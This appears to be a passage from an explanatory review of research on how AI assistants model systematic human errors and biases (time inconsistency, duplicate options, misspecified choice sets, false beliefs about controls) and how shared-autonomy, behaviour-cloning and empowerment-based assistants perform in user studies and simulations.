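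A person with hyperbolic preferences may or may not see the temptation coming. Evans and colleagues call these two types Sophisticated and Naive, and use this formula for the value of an action at delay d:

value = utility ÷ (1 + k × d) + the average value, at delay d + 1, of the next action

Naive and Sophisticated people differ only in how they predict their next action. A Naive person assumes they will choose it using today's view of the future, at delay d + 1, while a Sophisticated person knows they will choose it with the delay reset to 0. Both types still choose actions by applying the Boltzmann formula to the resulting values, so the model keeps the noise and adds systematic bias.

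The simulated person walks around a small grid containing two doughnut shops, a noodle shop and a vegetarian cafe. A Naive walker takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes the second doughnut shop on the way and gives in to temptation. This path makes little sense for an unbiased person with full knowledge, who could have gone to the first doughnut shop, which was closer. A Sophisticated walker with the same preferences takes a longer route that avoids the second shop.

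The model also represents the walker's beliefs as a probability for each possible state of the world, such as whether the noodle shop is open, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as the walker sees more. Suppose the noodle shop is closed and the walker takes the longer route to the cafe, which passes the noodle shop. They may be avoiding doughnuts, or they may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. A computer that assumes the walker has full knowledge rules out the second explanation. In a similar example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, and the computer infers that they wanted a walk.

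Evans and colleagues use Bayes' rule to infer the walker's utilities, beliefs, noise, strength of discounting and type together. In one test the walker chose doughnuts on two of three walks, yet the model gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the vegetarian cafe. A model without time inconsistency implied that they preferred doughnuts and that the visit to the cafe was noise. A probability as modest as 0.59 is appropriate, since three walks leave several explanations open. It rose when Evans and colleagues gave high noise a lower prior probability.

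They then asked real people to explain the same paths:

- In the first experiment, 120 people saw two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe, and then rated explanations for a third. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for the Naive path and avoiding it for the Sophisticated one.
- In the second, 31 people wrote explanations for the Naive path and 40 for the Sophisticated one, without knowing what the walker wanted or believed. The model and the participants agreed on the three leading kinds of explanation for each path. Both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above time inconsistency.
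- In the third, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54% of them concluded that the walker preferred the cafe.

The last result is weak support for the model. Evans and colleagues report a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but 50 independent yes-or-no answers would give about 14, and an even split is within either margin. More importantly, all three experiments test whether the model's inferences match people's judgements about an imaginary walker, not whether it can recover a real walker's preferences. Evans and colleagues themselves call for better standards than human inference.

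A computer that models a person's bias correctly can find ways to help that it would otherwise miss. Çelikok and colleagues describe an automated car taking someone to a vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop, where the passenger would take over and stop. A car that predicted this could propose a detour two steps longer, which the passenger may accept because taking control is also a nuisance. In simulations, the computer learned people's limitations and nudged them towards better decisions, provided it already had a suitable kind of model to fit.

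### When the computer has the wrong options

A model can make systematic errors even when it describes the person's values and beliefs correctly. The Boltzmann formula compares the chosen action with every alternative, so the probability it assigns to that action depends on how the computer counts the alternatives and whether the person considered them.

The Boltzmann model can give misleading probabilities when some options are nearly identical, because it counts each one separately. Suppose a robot could pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and both paths are equally good. The model gives each a probability of 50%. Adding two more paths on the right that barely differ from the first lowers the probability of going left to 25%, though nothing about the left path has changed. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) points out that near-identical options are normal in physical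 movement, since between any two paths there are always more.

Their alternative, LESS (for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), reduces the weight of paths that resemble many others:

probability of a path is proportional to exp(its reward) ÷ its total similarity to all available paths

The similarity between two paths is highest when their features match and falls along a bell curve as the features diverge. In the example, each right-hand path is one of three near-copies, so its weight is divided by three and the left path's probability returns to 50%.

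Bobu and colleagues tested for the duplicates problem with 80 people recruited online, excluding three for inattention. One group chose between a left path and a right path around an obstacle, and 47.5% chose left. The other group, of 37 people, had two extra paths on the right, and 41% chose left. For this second group, the Boltzmann model predicted 23%, which was significantly different from the result, and LESS predicted 47.5%, which was not. This is good evidence of the duplicates problem in a simple task, although 37 people are too few to establish that LESS is exactly right. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand paths over the others, which neither model predicted.

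A reward learner that uses the Boltzmann model therefore learns too little from a demonstration that has many close alternatives and too much from one that has few. In simulations with known rewards, LESS and the Boltzmann model each inferred the reward better than the other when the simulated people followed that model. These results show that the model should match the person, but they don't show which model matches real people.

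Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a real robot arm carrying a coffee mug. A computer cannot list every path the arm could take, so it compares the demonstration with a random sample. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop and the computer used one demonstration at a time, LESS gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann model across samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths. The advantage disappeared with larger samples. When the computer combined all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the experiment measured consistency, not accuracy.

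The other difficulty is that the computer may compare a person's choice with options that the person never considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts, because of their flashy packaging, and misses a cheaper packet nearby that contains more peanuts. The computer assumes that the shopper compared the two, and infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

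This error also grows with each purchase. Suppose the computer starts with even odds that the expensive packet is worth 1 more or 1 less to the shopper than the cheap one. At a beta of 1, each purchase of the expensive packet multiplies the odds that it is worth more by e, so four purchases raise them to about 55 to 1. Yet the purchases contain no information about which packet the shopper prefers, because the shopper saw only one.

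Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated paths through four grids containing lava. The person always chose the best path on their own list, but the robot sometimes had a different list in mind. The damage depended on how the lists differed. The median loss from using the wrong list was zero for every kind of mismatch, but the averages varied widely:

- When the lists overlapped and both contained the best path, the average loss was about zero.
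- When the robot's list contained all of the person's options plus a better one, the average loss was 0.23.
- When the robot's list contained a better path but also lacked some of the person's options, the average loss was 2.06. For comparison, reaching the goal earned 2.

A few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7, account for most of that last average. They occurred when the person's choice was the worst path on the robot's list. In one example, the person had only two paths, both bad, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list also included several shorter paths with less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible.

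Some mismatches do no harm on average. If one list contains the other and the person would choose the same path from either, swapping the lists turns any loss into an equal gain, so the average is zero when both arrangements are equally likely. Real mistakes need not be symmetrical in this way. Freedman and colleagues tentatively suggest giving the robot a large list, which makes the disastrous mismatch less likely. This would not have helped with the peanuts, because the computer's list was already larger than the shopper's and the packet the shopper bought was the worst on it.

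A more direct remedy is to model what the person notices. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) try to infer from a person's actions which objects that person tends to notice. They tested the method in driving scenarios taken from real traffic, but the drivers whose attention they inferred were trained computer programs.

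### People differ, and they change

An engineer with a complete catalogue of biases would still not know which ones apply to a given person. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that a realistic model has to be personal, contextual and dynamic. Their position paper sets out research questions and reports no experiments.

Feedback is personal in that it depends on the personality and knowledge of the person giving it. An expert may be able to demonstrate a task almost perfectly, while a novice cannot but may still be able to judge other people's attempts. Context also matters, because people can take different amounts of care with the same system. A doctor checking medical advice is likely to be more careful than someone using a phone assistant. Cultural norms may also affect how people respond.

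People's errors also change over time as they learn, get tired and lose interest, while most models assume that people behave the same way throughout. At the joystick, early wrong pushes may reflect unfamiliarity with the arm, and late ones boredom. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) have since studied the effect of learning mathematically in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They consider a person whose average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, and a person who gradually approaches the best Boltzmann policy. For each, they prove that some methods of inferring the reward have guarantees and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

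Lindner and El-Assady also criticise the usual way of testing methods against imperfect people. They welcome B-Pref, a benchmark that simulates people who make mistakes, skip comparisons or give too much weight to what they saw most recently. But its designers did not base these behaviours on research into cognitive biases or on human data, so a method could do well on the benchmark and still fail with real users.

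Advocates of modelling errors as systematic concede that researchers use simple models because these make learning tractable, and that more realistic ones will probably make it harder. A detailed model can also be wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) warns that assuming the wrong bias can lead to arbitrarily bad results. For example, if a computer attributes a graduate student's long nights of writing to hyperbolic discounting, it may infer that the student enjoys them. In the canteen example, if the person is not myopic and takes the meal 89% of the time, but the computer assumes a discount factor of 0.5, it would conclude that the meal was worth about 25 snacks instead of 3.

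## The case for helping people without inferring a reward

Any model of a person can be wrong, so some researchers try to help people without inferring a reward function from their behaviour. *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Reddy, 2022) presents some methods that model a user's false beliefs about a machine and another that assumes as little as possible about how the user behaves.

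### Copying the person

Behaviour cloning predicts a person's next action without modelling why they take it. A neural network takes a description of the state and outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probabilities of the actions people took in recorded play. The network has no reward function and no beta. Someone who thinks the joystick works in reverse poses no special problem, because the network learns that this person pushes right when fetching the cup on the left.

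A copy only predicts actions, so Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained a helper program to work alongside one. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for 20 points. For each of five kitchen layouts, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people. They trained one copy on half of the games and a second copy on the other half, to stand in for a new person in tests. They then trained the helper by reinforcement learning, treating the first copy's actions as part of the environment.

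The usual alternative, self-play, trains a program with itself as the partner. This works well in competitive games, where an opponent's unexpected mistake can only help the program. In a cooperative game, the same mistake hurts both players, and a program trained only with itself has not learned to anticipate it.

Carroll and colleagues tested this with 60 people recruited online. Each person played all five layouts with one kind of partner, trained with the copy, with itself, or with a varied population of programs. The partner trained with the copy scored higher than both others in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Across all layouts, its advantage over self-play (p = 0.01) and population training (p < 0.01) was statistically significant. This is good evidence that some human data is better than none. The study did not include a partner that inferred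 people's goals, so it can't show that copying is better than inference.

Copying needs a lot of data for what it delivers. Each recorded game lasted about 1,200 time steps, and Carroll and colleagues still had to design 64 features of the kitchen by hand so that the copies would generalise. The copies sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers made a copy act at random after three steps in the same place. In two layouts the copies were poor models of people, which probably explains why the helper had no clear advantage there. The copies also could not learn to work around a stubborn partner during play, as people did.

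A copy of a person reproduces their mistakes along with everything else, which helps predict their actions but doesn't identify which ones were mistakes. A copy of the myopic person in the canteen example would predict snacks 65% of the time, but that wouldn't settle whether to fetch the meal. Carroll and colleagues avoided this question because the game supplied the reward and all the players shared the goal of serving soup.

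### Learning from task feedback

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the need for a known goal by training the assistant on success and failure. Their main test was Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The assistant can see the craft's position, speed and tilt, but not the flags. It treats the player's key presses as another sensor reading and learns a Q-value for each action from all of these inputs.

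The reward for this learning has two parts. One is a formula, known in advance, that penalises speed and tilt, since these are dangerous wherever the player wants to land. The other is feedback at the end of each attempt, large and positive for landing at the intended site and large and negative for crashing or leaving the screen. If certain key presses tend to come before successful landings on the left, the network can learn the connection without any theory of why the player pressed those keys.

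An assistant that always took the highest-valued action would often ignore the player, who would then lose the ability to see what their own inputs do and correct them. Reddy and colleagues therefore let the assistant override only actions that are bad enough. For each action, let Q′ be its Q-value minus the lowest Q-value available. An action a is acceptable if

Q′(a) ≥ (1 − tolerance) × Q′(best action)

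and the assistant carries out whichever acceptable action is most similar to the player's. Suppose that moving left is worth 10, staying still 8 and moving right 2. Subtracting the lowest value gives 8, 6 and 0. With a tolerance of 0.5, an action needs a score of at least 4, so moving left and staying still are both acceptable. A player who asks to stay still does so, and one who asks to move right also stays still, because that is the closest acceptable action. At a tolerance of 0 the assistant always takes the best action, and at 1 the player has full control.

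The rule does bring back a small assumption about people, that what they ask for resembles what would help them. If someone thinks the stick is reversed, the acceptable action closest to their input may be the less useful one. In simulation, the best tolerance was about 0.5 for pilots who were slow to react or sometimes pressed the wrong key, but 0 for a pilot who only signalled left or right and never used the main engine.

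Simulated pilots performed much better with the assistant, though their success rates stayed low. The slow-reacting pilot's rate of successful landings rose from 15% alone to 28.7% with help, and its crash rate fell from 75% to 18.6%. The assistant alone succeeded on only 2.6% of attempts because it didn't know where to land.

Reddy and colleagues then ran two studies with real people:

- Twelve people played Lunar Lander for 30 attempts alone and 30 with an assistant, at a tolerance of 0.6. The researchers strengthened the craft's legs because the standard game was too hard. Every participant had significantly more successes and fewer crashes with help, and the overall effects were large (F(1, 11) = 165 for successes and 260 for crashes, both p < 0.0001). The pairs also succeeded more often than the assistant alone, but crashed more often. Participants found the assistant somewhat inconsistent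 and too keen on steadying the craft.
- Four people flew a real quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, for 20 flights in each condition. They had to land on a pad with the camera facing a particular object, such as a red chair. The assistant knew where the pad was but not which object to face. Help again increased successes (F(1, 3) = 44.1) and reduced crashes (F(1, 3) = 62.3), both with p < 0.01. People tended to turn the camera first and then leave the flying to the assistant. Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal because of the sample size.

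However, somebody has to provide the feedback. In the game, the software could generate it from the flags' positions, and in the drone study an experimenter who knew the assigned object pressed a button to confirm success. At home, only the user knows the goal, so they would have to press the button themselves. The simulated teams needed between 236 and 800 training attempts. Reddy and colleagues reduced this burden in both studies by first training the assistant without a user, but learning what a particular person's inputs mean still takes that person's time.

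*Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020) describes an assistant that doesn't use feedback about the person's goal. It makes the smallest changes to the person's actions that satisfy a set of constraints, which are the same whatever the goal is. The assistant significantly improved the performance of human and simulated pilots in Lunar Lander and a drone task. But a designer has to supply the constraints, and they can't help someone choose between two safe places to land.

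Reddy and colleagues also found in simulation that inferring the goal worked better than using the raw inputs when the possible goals were known and the model of the user was roughly right. They recommend inference in that case.

### Increasing the person's influence

Empowerment-based assistance needs neither a goal nor, in principle, any feedback. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot that operates several doors. If the person wants door C, a robot that infers goals may wrongly decide that they want door B and open only that one. An empowering robot opens both B and C. It leaves door A closed because the person is too big to fit through it, and door D closed because it leads to the same place as C.

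Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can determine what happens. For a sequence of actions starting in state s, it is

empowerment(s) = the maximum of [H(final state) − H(final state, given the actions)]

where H is entropy and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. Suppose a joystick reliably moves an arm to one of two places. With both pushes equally likely, the final state has an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing the push removes all of it, so empowerment is 1 bit. If someone unplugs the stick, knowing the push removes nothing and empowerment is 0. When every action has a certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct states the person can reach. An assistant that clears a path and increases this number from four to eight raises empowerment from 2 bits to 3.

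Du and colleagues compared this with goal inference in a small grid, where a simulated person could not move the blocks in their way but an assistant could. With the person at the centre and blocks on all four sides, the results over 100 trials were as follows:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
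| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square in the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and neither could make progress. Du and colleagues point out that the assistant would have moved the block if it had switched to empowerment at that moment, and they suggest combining the two methods.

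Du and colleagues also tested an assistant with 20 people playing Lunar Lander. Computing empowerment exactly was too slow, so they used the spread of the craft's final positions after ten random sequences of actions. Participants landed successfully on 33% of attempts when the assistant's reward included this bonus and 17% when it did not (p < 0.0001). The bonus helped mainly by keeping the craft steadier. Both assistants were also rewarded for landing at the right site, so the study shows that empowerment is a useful addition to task feedback, but not that it can replace it. When the bonus was weighted too heavily, the assistant overrode the player and hovered, because landing rules out every other site.

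*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the idea to larger tasks. Its measure, effective empowerment, uses the actions the person tends to take instead of the best ones. One network learns to score how likely each future state is, given the present state and the actions of the person and the assistant. A second network does the same without the person's action as input. The assistant's reward is the difference between their scores. If knowing the person's action doubles the probability of the future state, the reward is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69.

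In three Overcooked kitchens, this assistant scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3 when paired with a cloned human player rather than a real person. An assistant that inferred rewards scored 60.3, 6.0 and 39.2, and one that moved at random scored 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3. This version of reward inference was no better than random movement in the second and third kitchens, so it is a weak baseline.

The 2024 work also offers a proof that connects empowerment with reward. If the assistant looks far enough ahead,

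the square root of effective empowerment ≤ (beta ÷ e) × the person's average reward

More empowerment therefore guarantees more reward, but the proof assumes that the person follows the Boltzmann model, which is why beta appears in the formula. The method can run without that assumption, but only without the guarantee. The proof also averages over reward functions spread evenly across all states, so the guarantee does not apply to a person with one particular goal.

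The main objection is that influence over the future is different from getting what one wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* acknowledges that a family with a new child has fewer choices of holiday, and that an assistant should not discourage people from having children for that reason. Empowerment also doesn't depend on whether people understand their own influence. A reversed joystick gives its user the same 1 bit of empowerment as a normal one, because each push still determines where the arm goes. An assistant would therefore gain nothing by correcting it.

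Another difficulty is deciding whose influence to increase. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that helping one user can disempower a bystander. In its example, the bystander's actions can lead to many different futures without the assistant, but once the assistant is helping someone else, they all lead to the same one.

### A reply from those who infer goals

The grid experiment suggests that goal inference breaks down when there are many possible goals. However, *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant that infers goals from more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. The assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the person's plan. Both players gain a point each time either one correctly places or removes a block, and lose one each time either does so incorrectly. This is an assistance game, in which the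 person and the assistant share a reward function that only the person knows at first.

A neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. The assistant uses both predictions to simulate the results of its possible actions before choosing one. The network learns from many games that the assistant plays with a simulated person whose plan is known, so its predictions depend on how realistic the simulated person is.

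Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Two maximised reward, and one of these approximated the Boltzmann model. Three were behaviour clones, trained on different parts of a set of 18 games by five people. The other three used a method called piKL, which plans ahead for reward but favours the actions that a clone considers likely. For the clones and piKL, the table gives the versions trained on all the games:

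| Model of the person | Error in predicting people who built alone | Share of house built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser, roughly Boltzmann | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximiser with planning | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behaviour clone | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward maximisers predicted people badly and built much too fast. The clone predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated until it fell far behind real builders. piKL was nearly as accurate as the clone and built at about the same speed as people. The roughly Boltzmann player was much faster than people, so its beta was probably too high and a noisier version might have done better.

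With the piKL player, the finished goal-inferring assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert's help built 3%. In a study with real players, participants did a practice round, then built the same house alone and with each kind of help. They rated the goal-inferring assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitating one 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the goal-inferring assistant than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). When a player removed one or two blocks that the goal-inferring assistant had misplaced, the assistant often removed the other misplaced blocks.

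These results show that an assistant can infer a person's goal even when there are many possible goals, at least when the goals resemble each other, as houses do, and the assistant has practised on similar ones. They also show that behaviour cloning can help with goal inference, since the best model of the person relied on a clone. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with an empowering one. They also chose the plan that the players worked towards, so the study did not test whether the assistant could infer what someone wants when nobody else knows it.

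## Evidence from shared control and joint tasks

Shared control and joint tasks are good settings for testing whether people's errors are mostly random or mostly systematic, which simulations cannot show. Researchers usually assign the goal in these tasks, so they can compare people's actions with the best actions for reaching it. In a decisive experiment, researchers would test real people, infer what they want, and compare a noise model with a bias model, but each of the main studies does only part of this.

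### How shared autonomy infers a goal

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, built a system that infers which object a user wants while helping them steer a robot arm to it. It models the user as noisily rational. Each possible goal has a cost function (a reward function with its sign reversed), and the probability of a sequence of joystick inputs falls exponentially with its total cost. This is the maximum-entropy model that Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi drivers. The model also assumes that users steer as if they were getting no help.

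The computer applies Bayes' rule to the user's joystick inputs to get a probability for each goal. It ignores the arm's movement, which partly reflects its own help. If it counted that movement, helping the arm towards the cup would raise the probability it assigns to the cup without any new information from the user.

It then has to choose a movement while still unsure of the goal. Planning perfectly under this uncertainty takes too much computation, so Javdani and colleagues use an approximation called hindsight optimisation, which supposes that the true goal will become known at the next time step. For each possible movement, the computer works out the cost of finishing the task under each goal, and averages these costs:

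expected cost of a movement = the sum over goals of P(goal) × cost of the movement for that goal

The computer picks the movement with the lowest expected cost, after adding a penalty for departing from what the user asked for. A longer account of the method, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), points out that learning the goal immediately is the best case, so the estimated cost is never higher than the true cost. In the 2015 experiment, the computer also calculated each cost as if the robot would finish the task alone, so the noisy-rational model affected only the probabilities of the goals.

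Suppose the cup is ahead and to the left, and the bottle is ahead and to the right. Moving forward lowers the cost by 1 unit whichever object the person wants. Moving left lowers it by 1.2 if they want the cup but raises it by 0.8 if they want the bottle. At even odds, moving forward lowers the cost by 1 on average and moving left by 0.2, so the arm moves forward and helps while the goal is still uncertain. If we ignore the penalty, moving left is better only when the probability of the cup exceeds 90%.

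### Users respond to the help

Javdani and colleagues compared this system with a simpler one that picks the most likely object and gives more help as the hand gets closer to it. Ten people, all with experience in robotics, used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup once with each system. They were faster with hindsight optimisation (F(1, 9) = 12.98, p = 0.006) and used the joysticks less (F(1, 9) = 7.76, p = 0.021).

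However, they did not like it more. Their average answer was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (preferring the simpler system) to 7 (preferring hindsight optimisation), though this was not significantly different from the neutral 4. One participant disliked the feeling that the system had a mind of its own.

Both systems used the same noisy-rational goal predictor, so the study supports helping with several goals at once but doesn't show whether a different model of the user would have inferred the goals better. It also suggests that people care about more than reaching the goal. Participants who preferred the simpler system often pushed against the help. In one plotted example, the user opposed even the movements that the computer would have made if it had been told the right object, so the user seems to have wanted a different path.

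The assumption that users ignore the robot's help looks doubtful. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that has correctly inferred that the user wants a tissue, but whose most efficient movement could equally well lead to a cup. The user cannot tell that the robot has inferred the goal, and so keeps steering. The paper proposes that the robot move in a way that makes the goal obvious.

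*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) reports a user study in which the interface gave people feedback about the robot's inferred goal. Feedback increased the share of time that the robot's guess matched the assigned goal, and the effect of feedback condition was significant both when people shelved objects (F(4, 96) = 8.15) and when they sorted them (F(4, 96) = 20.89, both p < 0.001). The inference method was the same in every condition, so the improvement came from people changing how they used the joystick. Their inputs therefore depended on what they knew about the robot as well as on what they wanted. Someone who wrongly thinks that the robot has misunderstood may push the joystick too much every time, a systematic error that the 2015 model would treat as noise.

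People can also change their minds. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) includes a scenario in which users switch from one item on a desk to another halfway through, which makes the robot's predictions fluctuate. A robot that assumes a fixed goal treats the earlier inputs as evidence against the new goal. For example, after three pushes towards a cup, it needs three equally informative pushes towards a bottle to return to even odds.

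Recent systems still infer the wrong goal fairly often. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 12 people shared control of a robot arm with a new system and with an earlier one, CASPER. Both used a foundation model, meaning a large pretrained AI model, to anticipate likely goals. CASPER often inferred the wrong task, and users had to override it until it found the right one. The new system inferred goals more accurately, but the comparison does not show whether a better model of human error would have helped CASPER. Mistakes also arise when the system's list of possible goals is incomplete or inaccurate. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) treats this as the realistic case, and its study with 18 people included such lists.

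The review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes the central problem as inferring intent from "limited and noisy inputs". "Noisy" fits the inputs of a user with a shaky hand, but not those of a user who has misunderstood the controls.

### A user who has the joystick backwards

Suppose the person with the reversed joystick, who wants the cup on the left, uses this kind of system. The computer starts with even odds and assumes that the user understands the stick. The person is now less erratic than in the earlier calculations, so under this assumption someone who wants the bottle is e squared, or about 7.4, times as likely to make each push to the right as someone who wants the cup.

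One push raises the probability of the bottle to 88%, and a second raises it to 98%. If moving right has the same potential losses and gains as moving left in the example above, the arm will now head for the bottle by itself. Three pushes give odds of e⁶, or about 400 to 1, in favour of the wrong object. Counting only the joystick inputs as evidence does not help, because the inputs themselves are misleading. As before, a model that included the person's belief would count the same pushes as evidence for the cup.

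A real user would probably notice a reversed joystick after a push or two. False beliefs about inertia or timing are harder to notice, so they are more likely to last long enough to mislead a computer.

### Inferring what people believe about the controls

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy and colleagues try to learn these beliefs from behaviour. They keep the Boltzmann model with soft Q-values and a beta of 1, but calculate the Q-values from the person's internal model of the dynamics instead of the real transition probabilities. Under this model, a person can fail repeatedly while making decisions that are good given their beliefs.

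Ordinary methods of learning dynamics use records of a state, an action and the state that followed. A computer could use those records to learn how the joystick works, but not how the person thinks it works. The records don't include the state the person expected to reach, so the computer has to infer it from the action they chose.

The method that Reddy and colleagues propose is called inverse soft Q-learning. The person first performs several training tasks whose reward functions the computer already knows. Each task has its own Q-values, but the internal dynamics are the same for all of them. For any guess at the two, the computer can calculate how far they are from satisfying the soft Bellman equation:

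Bellman error(s, a) = Q(s, a) − the average of [r(s, a, s′) + gamma × V(s′)] over the next states s′ that the person expects

It then adjusts the Q-values and the internal dynamics together to minimise

−(the sum of the log probabilities of the person's actions) + (rho ÷ 2) × (the sum of the squared Bellman errors)

Lowering the first term makes the observed actions more probable. The second term ties the Q-values to the internal dynamics, and rho sets how strictly. Without the second term, the computer could use any Q-values that fitted the actions, and the results would show nothing about what the person believed.

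The training tasks need known rewards because a push to the right could come from someone who wants the bottle or from someone who wants the cup and thinks the stick works in reverse. If the computer is told the task is to fetch the cup, only the second explanation fits. Reddy and colleagues say their method could in principle work with unknown rewards, but that learning the correct internal dynamics was usually too difficult in practice.

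Even when the reward is known, a single training task may not be enough to identify what a person believes their actions do, because the data could fit someone who believes that every action leads straight to the target. Using several tasks with different targets rules out this explanation. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the person expects each action to have the real effect of some available action, as when someone confuses left with right. This assumption helped when the confusion was the same everywhere, but had mixed results when it varied from place to place.

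Once the computer has learned the internal dynamics, it can help without inferring the final goal. It works out from the user's input which state they expect to reach next, then takes the action most likely to lead there in reality. When the user with the reversed joystick pushes right, the computer moves the arm left. Reddy and colleagues call this internal-to-real dynamics transfer.

They first tested the method on simulated users. One user had to move an object to a target but behaved as if inertia did not exist, so it kept circling the target or left the screen. The computer correctly learned that this user expected each key to set the object's speed directly, and with the computer's help the user tended to go straight to the target.

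Another simulation tested reward inference with a user who moved around a grid of 49 squares using four direction keys. The user was wrong about what the keys did, in the same way on every square. Standard maximum causal entropy inference, which assumes that the user knows what the keys do, could not learn the user's reward function. The same method learned accurate rewards when Reddy and colleagues gave it the internal dynamics that their algorithm had inferred. A method that learned the rewards and the dynamics together did better than random but much worse than learning the dynamics first. This is clear evidence that a false belief can make reward inference fail, but the simulated user was severely confused and otherwise behaved exactly as the model assumes.

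### Twelve people playing Lunar Lander

To test whether real people have such beliefs, Reddy and colleagues recruited 12 participants to play Lunar Lander. Each of the nine possible landing sites was a separate task with a known reward. Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers represented internal dynamics as a probability distribution over 100 versions of the game's physics, which differed in seven settings such as engine power and game speed.

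Game speed mattered most. The players' actions made more sense in a slower game than the real one, as if they were underestimating gravity. Because some participants played with help first, the researchers trained each person's assistant on the unassisted play of earlier participants, then checked that the person's own unassisted play led to the same model. If it did, the players shared an error, which would be hard to explain as independent random slips.

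Participants landed successfully more often with help (F(1, 11) = 109.58) and crashed less often (F(1, 11) = 126.33, both p < 0.0001). The craft moved 30% more slowly on average, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84, which let them steady it better. They also rated a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
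| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

All of these differences were significant except the one for "my actions were carried out". Without help, people mostly felt that the game had carried out their key presses but not their intentions, as we would expect if they had a false idea of what the keys would do.

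However, the study compared this assistance with no assistance, not with an assistant that inferred goals from a noisy-rational model. The failure of reward inference appeared only in the simulation. The better landings are not strong evidence that people held false beliefs, because the assistant trained by deep reinforcement learning also greatly improved landings without modelling what people believed. Hong and colleagues later studied whether a wrong model of real Lunar Lander players distorts the inferred reward.

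The learned game speed also has other possible explanations. Reddy and colleagues note that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The slower game may also have fitted better partly because the players were noisier than the model's fixed beta of 1 allows. Each key press has a smaller effect in a slower game, so the differences between Q-values may shrink, which makes the predicted behaviour more random. Fitting beta and game speed together would have helped to separate their effects.

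### Mistakes that people repeat

Habit, like false beliefs, can make people repeat mistakes. Laidlaw and Dragan, in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. A computer that knows the person's reward function and uses the Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day, with the same confidence as on the first.

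The model calculates the probability of an action from the current state, the reward function and beta. If the reward is known and beta is fixed, earlier actions cannot change its predictions, so it cannot learn from the repetition. If the reward is unknown, a repeated mistake can change only the computer's estimate of what the person wants, as it did with the reversed joystick.

Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative is to apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead of separate actions:

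P(policy) is proportional to exp(beta × the policy's expected total reward)

A base distribution also sets how consistent people are likely to be before the reward is taken into account. After each action, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the policies that made that action likely. Under this model, a person can therefore make consistent mistakes, and the computer can learn what they are.

A simplified version has two routes, with A worth 1 less than B, a beta of 2, and three possible policies: always take A, always take B, or toss a coin each day. Applying the formula to each policy's average daily reward gives probabilities of 9%, 67% and 24%, so the probability of A on the first day is 21%. Seeing A four days in a row rules out the policy of always taking B and makes the coin toss unlikely. The probability of A on the fifth day is then 93%, while under the ordinary Boltzmann model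 it would still be 12%.

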